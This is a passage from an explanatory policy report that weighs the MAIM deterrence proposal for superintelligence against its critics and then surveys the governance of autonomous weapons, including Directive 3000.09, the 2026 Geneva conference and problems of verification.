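Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it matures, even if nobody has attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, in which a state holds back because it expects its project to fail.

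Like other forms of denial, MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A ruined training run sets a project back even if its owners never learn who ruined it, and that risk may discourage them from starting. But they may still blame someone and retaliate, possibly against the wrong country.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps states permanently ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because it only has to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

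*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AI race, shows why the difference matters. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of disarming it, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The strike breaks even when *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10 (invented values), a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile once *V* exceeds about 122, while one with a 10 percent chance requires *V* to exceed 9,100. A secure second strike keeps *π* low, which makes waiting the better choice.

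This model assumes that the winner of an AI race dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no second strike. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the catastrophe too. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a country much less reason to wait than it does in a nuclear standoff. Under MAIM, the country that is behind can act, but only until its rival succeeds.

### Knowing when to act

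A state can't stop a rival's project in time unless it knows how far along the project is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states will know. Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Arnold also warns that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites, are developing advanced models. Each side would have good reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it.

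A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for ordinary cloud computing. Fear makes the second mistake more likely. Suppose a state would lose ten times as much if its rival achieved dominance as it would by carrying out an attack that was certain to prevent this. It does better to attack whenever it puts the chance of dominance above 10 percent. If its estimates are accurate and it attacks at just over 10 percent, it will be wrong almost nine times out of ten. Its rival can make the same calculation, and may attack first because it expects to be attacked.

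Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM's inspections would reduce it. That is a good answer if governments accept inspections, but if they don't, MAIM gives them a plan for attacking based on the same poor information.

### Drawing a red line

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that there is no obvious point at which to attack. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since added that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single step would seem worth a war.

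Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they consider an intelligence recursion specific enough. They argue that rivals should act if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing its successors without people. But people may hand over this work gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when they had stopped making any important decisions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

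Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. If an AI project is secret, rivals may also be unsure whether anyone has crossed the line.

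David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. MAIM probably works best if the recursion takes several months, because rivals would then have time to respond. If it takes a decade, governments may never see an emergency that justifies an attack.

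### Projects that could survive sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI. Progress in algorithms and chips doesn't depend on a few huge data centres, and as both improve, developers will need less computing power to match today's best models. They may also learn to train a model across many smaller sites. An attack could destroy a data centre and still leave developers with the knowledge of how to build the model.

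Cyberattacks may also be less effective than MAIM requires. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, but he expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. AI could also help the defender, since a large project could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if these defences succeeded, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks.

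Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland with missiles unless it used nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the missiles arrived might also be able to stop them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection takes time and money. A company that moves its computers into bunkers, splits its training among many sites and vets all its employees will fall behind competitors that don't. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, when the leading projects will probably still need enormous data centres, but weaker if a government pays for the protection and all its laboratories have to accept the same delay.

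### When the prize outweighs the threat

Rehman and colleagues also objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to abandon its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as it would if a rival destroyed it.

Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 10, and *q* is the chance that sabotage stops it. The expected value of trying is 100(1 − *q*) − 10, which is positive unless *q* is above 90 percent. If the rival also imposed a loss of 50 when sabotage succeeded, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips, the expected value would fall to 90 − 150*q*, and any chance of sabotage above 60 percent would deter the project. These numbers are invented, but they show that sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a project if the victim loses only the project itself.

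Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Repeated sabotage would show the state how seriously its rivals objected, and protecting the project would use up money that could have gone into research. The state might also choose a less dangerous method than a recursion. If it ignored all this, its rivals would know it was bent on dominance. These benefits are real, but slowing the race and learning about a rival's intentions fall well short of claim 3. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, though, and say they don't believe a state would continue at all costs in practice.

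The threat also works only on leaders who take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. Those who do are unlikely to bomb a data centre, but they may not understand why a rival would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried, because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it.

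### A strike on a data centre

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how MAIM could cause the war it was meant to prevent. In their scenario, one of two nuclear-armed countries starts hiding its most advanced AI work. The other wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most powerful AI yet, and considers firing missiles at it to keep its threats credible.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they think it possible, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to keep the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage. The danger would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

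Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence would create this danger anyway. A country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. MAIM at least offers milder steps first. They also reject the charge from Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", saying that this better describes a bid for total dominance. The milder steps are an advantage as long as they work, but if a rival's cyber defences are good, a government could quickly run out of them and have to choose between a missile strike and abandoning its threat.

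American analysts have begun to discuss that choice openly. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the think tank CNAS on competition between the United States and China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he wrote that cyberattacks on Chinese AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the last and most dangerous option.

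*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers. Neither document is a statement of government policy, but the editorial suggests that China would not accept such a strike as legitimate self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand superintelligence. They compare this to MAD, which would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930.

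Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles during its 2026 war with the United States. But this is weak evidence about MAIM, because Iran was already at war and had no nuclear weapons.

### Racing, sabotage or cooperation

Official American rhetoric favours winning the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that an American race could provoke it to start.

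Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice between racing and holding back as a simple game. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes catastrophes more likely and might not bring dominance even to the winner, so they lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 and the payoff for racing alone to 3.

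A country that is sure its rival will hold back gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races. If there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is slightly better, because against a racing rival it brings 1 instead of 0. But if sabotage cut the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2 and left the others unchanged, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and they can't say whether MAIM or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. They consider deterrence worth studying but probably temporary, and international cooperation essential.

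Using a more recent model, the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but that each has an incentive to sabotage the other. In this model the two countries actually sabotage each other, whereas MAIM is supposed to make sabotage rare because both sides fear it. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers, such as losing control of AI.

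Some of MAIM's critics propose making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development and closely monitor each other's progress. The United States would also avoid falling far behind, and would disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends focusing on surviving whatever happens, without trying to limit the pace of AI.

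The advice to protect data centres is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave them vulnerable. Which is better depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If it comes gradually, well-protected countries have time to adjust and little reason to attack. If one country could gain an overwhelming lead within months, protecting its data centres would remove the last means of stopping it. Mazarr's gradual scenario fits the way new technologies usually spread, but a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, would be unlike earlier technologies, so past experience is a weak guide.

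### What MAIM would do about autonomous weapons

MAIM would do almost nothing about the autonomous weapons that armed forces now use or are testing. Its threats of sabotage apply to a few very large AI projects, and destroying even the world's largest data centre would not stop a Harpy or a small drone from choosing a target.

Sabotage might delay more advanced weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja include next-generation drones among the "superweapons" that a superintelligence could help design, and a very capable model might also coordinate thousands of drones better than current software can. But sabotaging the next model would not stop armed forces and their contractors from using existing models.

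MAIM could even increase the demand for autonomous weapons. A government that expected missile attacks on its data centres would want to protect them, probably with missile defences that can fire without human approval.

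## What rules and agreements back up deterrence?

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and the United States and China have agreed on little beyond keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. The best-known rule is an American military directive, which the Pentagon can change or waive by itself. Rules and agreements supported nuclear deterrence much more strongly during the Cold War.

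### What supported deterrence in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union supplemented deterrence with agreements on communication. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline so their leaders could exchange messages quickly. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which used notifications and shared information to keep naval encounters from escalating through misunderstanding. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks the 1972 agreement made accidental conflict slightly less likely.

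Treaties also limited the weapons themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, which helped each side trust its ability to retaliate. Later treaties eliminated medium-range missiles and reduced long-range ones. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Even the nuclear agreements are therefore weaker than they were.

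| Cold War measure | Problem it addressed | Closest equivalent for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders could not explain an accident quickly | A US-China channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Crews could misread each other's movements | A proposed agreement on autonomous incidents |
| Verified limits on missiles and warheads | One side's new weapons could threaten the other's second strike | None |

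### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define that phrase. Just Security reports that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. A person doesn't have to approve each attack. The crew of a Phalanx gun can exercise judgment when they switch on its automatic mode, since they have a fairly good idea of what might fly towards their ship in the next few minutes. An officer who sends a drone to search a town for an hour knows much less about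 what it will find.

The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who tries to defeat it. It must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Lawyers must review the weapon, and its operators need training and a clear way to turn its functions on and off. The directive requires the risk of hitting the wrong target to be acceptable for a weapon that can still do its job, not as low as possible.

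The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces can use it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require both reviews again.

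Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised defences that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles to protect bases, ships or drones. Weapons that select and kill people by themselves are not exempt, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which would be easy to claim during a war. The directive doesn't cover cyberweapons or mines.

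Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can therefore determine whether senior officials review it. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if an officer picks a particular tank formation for it to attack, but not if the officer tells it to attack any tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm whose target formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones could then search for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous.

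The directive lets officials approve any kind of autonomous weapon that meets its standards, so it is not a ban. Outsiders can't tell how strict those officials are, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Even if the directive makes American weapons safer, it does little to reassure China, which can't check how the Pentagon applies it or count on the policy lasting.

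### Changes since May 2026

Emil Michael, who is one of the reviewers because he holds the research post, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief, he said autonomous systems carry different levels of risk and the policy should account for those differences. That is sensible, since a machine that searches for mines endangers fewer people than one that hunts soldiers. He also expected the policy to change more often, which would make it harder for other countries to rely on.

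The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. No updated version appears to be public, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. These aims conflict in drones designed to keep attacking without a radio link.

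In April, the Pentagon made unannounced changes to the doctrine that American forces use to choose targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV. A new chapter describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The chapter is about the future and does not replace Directive 3000.09.

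In response to that story, a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the department doesn't count the gun's software as AI.

Congress could set firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would put the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. It would also partly define human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. Read literally, this could rule out attack drones that keep working after they lose their link to the operator.

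The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose nuclear targets. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law. Even if they did, the office in charge of testing the weapons might struggle to enforce them, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

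### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. CNA reports that opposition from major arms producers, including Russia and the United States, led to a weaker agreement. Both countries want more freedom to develop these weapons. Israel has also long opposed a new treaty.

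The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international "instrument". The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant achievement" after more than ten years of discussion. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, saw it as two more years of delay. Giving the experts something definite to write is progress, but the countries that prevented treaty negotiations in 2026 can also block a binding text in 2028.

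Most governments want to go further. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument. Such a resolution isn't binding, but it suggests that the consensus rule was a bigger obstacle in Geneva than a lack of support.

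Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a separate forum and adopt it without the opponents. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty might discourage some countries from buying autonomous weapons and some companies from making them, but it would do little to prevent an accident between American and Chinese forces if neither country joined.

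### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish between soldiers and civilians, take precautions, and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. If a drone can't tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle, sending it into a town that contains both is probably already illegal. A broad ban might also prevent the development of weapons that would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

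Supporters answer that existing law depends on people making judgments about an attack, while an autonomous weapon may choose its target long after the last person made a decision. If the swarm in Just Security's example searched for the scattered tanks and hit a civilian convoy, it would be unclear whether the officer who approved the original target was responsible. Existing law also largely leaves governments to review their own weapons, often in secret. The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

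Governments would still have to agree on what human control means. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the terms governments use. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". According to Just Security, "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as the American wording. A specific rule, such as a ban on weapons that target people, would be easier to apply than any of these phrases.

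Concern about who is responsible for civilian deaths is a fairly strong reason for a treaty, but a treaty designed mainly to protect people might do little for nuclear stability. Military radars are normally lawful targets, so a swarm could destroy a country's nuclear warning radar without breaking the law of war or a ban on targeting people. Reducing that danger would take different rules, such as limits on where automated forces may operate or which military sites they may attack.

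### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites this as evidence that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The promise was fairly easy to make because leaders generally want to keep that decision for themselves. The agreement still allows AI in the warning systems that leaders would rely on.

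The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers a wider range of military activity. The United States launched it in February 2023, and 60 countries have endorsed it, by Horowitz's count. He sees it as a start on shared norms of responsible behaviour. It is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not joined it.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. If the channel covers military accidents, it could become the closest thing to a hotline for automated forces. But it would help only if both sides answered, and China declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

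### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, and could notify each other of accidents before they led to fighting. He suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

In the earlier example of a faulty drone drifting towards a ship, country A could broadcast an agreed distress signal as soon as the drone lost track of its position. Country B's software could then wait for an officer instead of aiming a targeting radar. But B might suspect a trick, and Horowitz points out that it is hard to show that a software failure was an accident. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. If A had sent honest warnings for years, B would have more reason to believe one in a crisis.

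Sharing information can also help a rival. If the United States explained how it stops its drones from attacking the wrong ships, China could use the same methods to make its own drones more effective. Horowitz thinks techniques that improve safety without improving performance would be the easiest to share, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He admits that nobody has worked out an equivalent for AI.

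### Why inspectors can't easily check autonomy

Arms inspectors usually rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors verified compliance with the treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 and permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside but had a different arrangement of warheads. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off.

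No comparable instrument can measure autonomy, which depends largely on software. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire attack by itself, according to Just Security. Anduril reportedly designed the system to require an operator's approval for each attack, but a foreign government watching the drone fly would have trouble confirming that.

Inspecting the software would help only briefly. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 drones have forbidden software, and inspectors examine 20 at random. They would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But even if all the drones passed, the country could install the forbidden software the next morning. Secretly building hundreds of long-range missiles would take much longer, and satellites might detect the work.

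Inspectors might also misunderstand the software. An AI model that recognises targets consists largely of numbers learned from examples and has few rules that a person can read. Fujimoto and Benz report that researchers are trying to work out how such models operate, but cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Governments would also be reluctant to allow a close inspection, since a rival that studied the software could learn how to fool it. AI develops faster than treaties are negotiated, so a treaty with detailed technical limits could be out of date before it took effect.

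### What could work without inspections

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and that governments could start with confidence-building measures. These measures reduce the risk of accidental war through openness and cooperation, without requiring anyone to give up weapons. They can work without inspections if a breach is easy to see or brings little advantage.

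Minimum distances are a good example of a rule that each side can check, using radar. If armed drones stayed 20 kilometres from a rival's ships, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need 12 minutes to reach one, which would give officers time to contact the other side if the drone had strayed. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cover the same distance in just over a minute, so the rule would be more useful against confusion than against a deliberate attack. Similar zones around nuclear warning radars and submarine bases would make drones less likely to attack them by mistake.

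Even without inspections, governments can promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, because most of them gain little by cheating. States with less secure nuclear forces are the exceptions, and Horowitz expects them to be less willing to sign.

Limits on how countries use autonomous weapons are easier to check than limits on owning them, because an attack can leave evidence. The petrol-station attack in Zaporizhzhia showed that investigators can tell from wreckage whether a drone had a link to an operator. The evidence would be weaker if the drone had an antenna, since investigators would have to find out whether anyone had used it. A country accused of a violation could release the weapon's targeting records, but its rival might think they were forged.

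Trust can be enough to restrain countries whose autonomous weapons are unreliable. In the earlier game, such a country does best to automate if it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will hold back. If talks and honest warnings raised that estimate to 60 percent, its best choice would be to hold back too. Once the weapons are reliable enough, trust no longer suffices, and an agreement would need a way to detect or penalize cheating.
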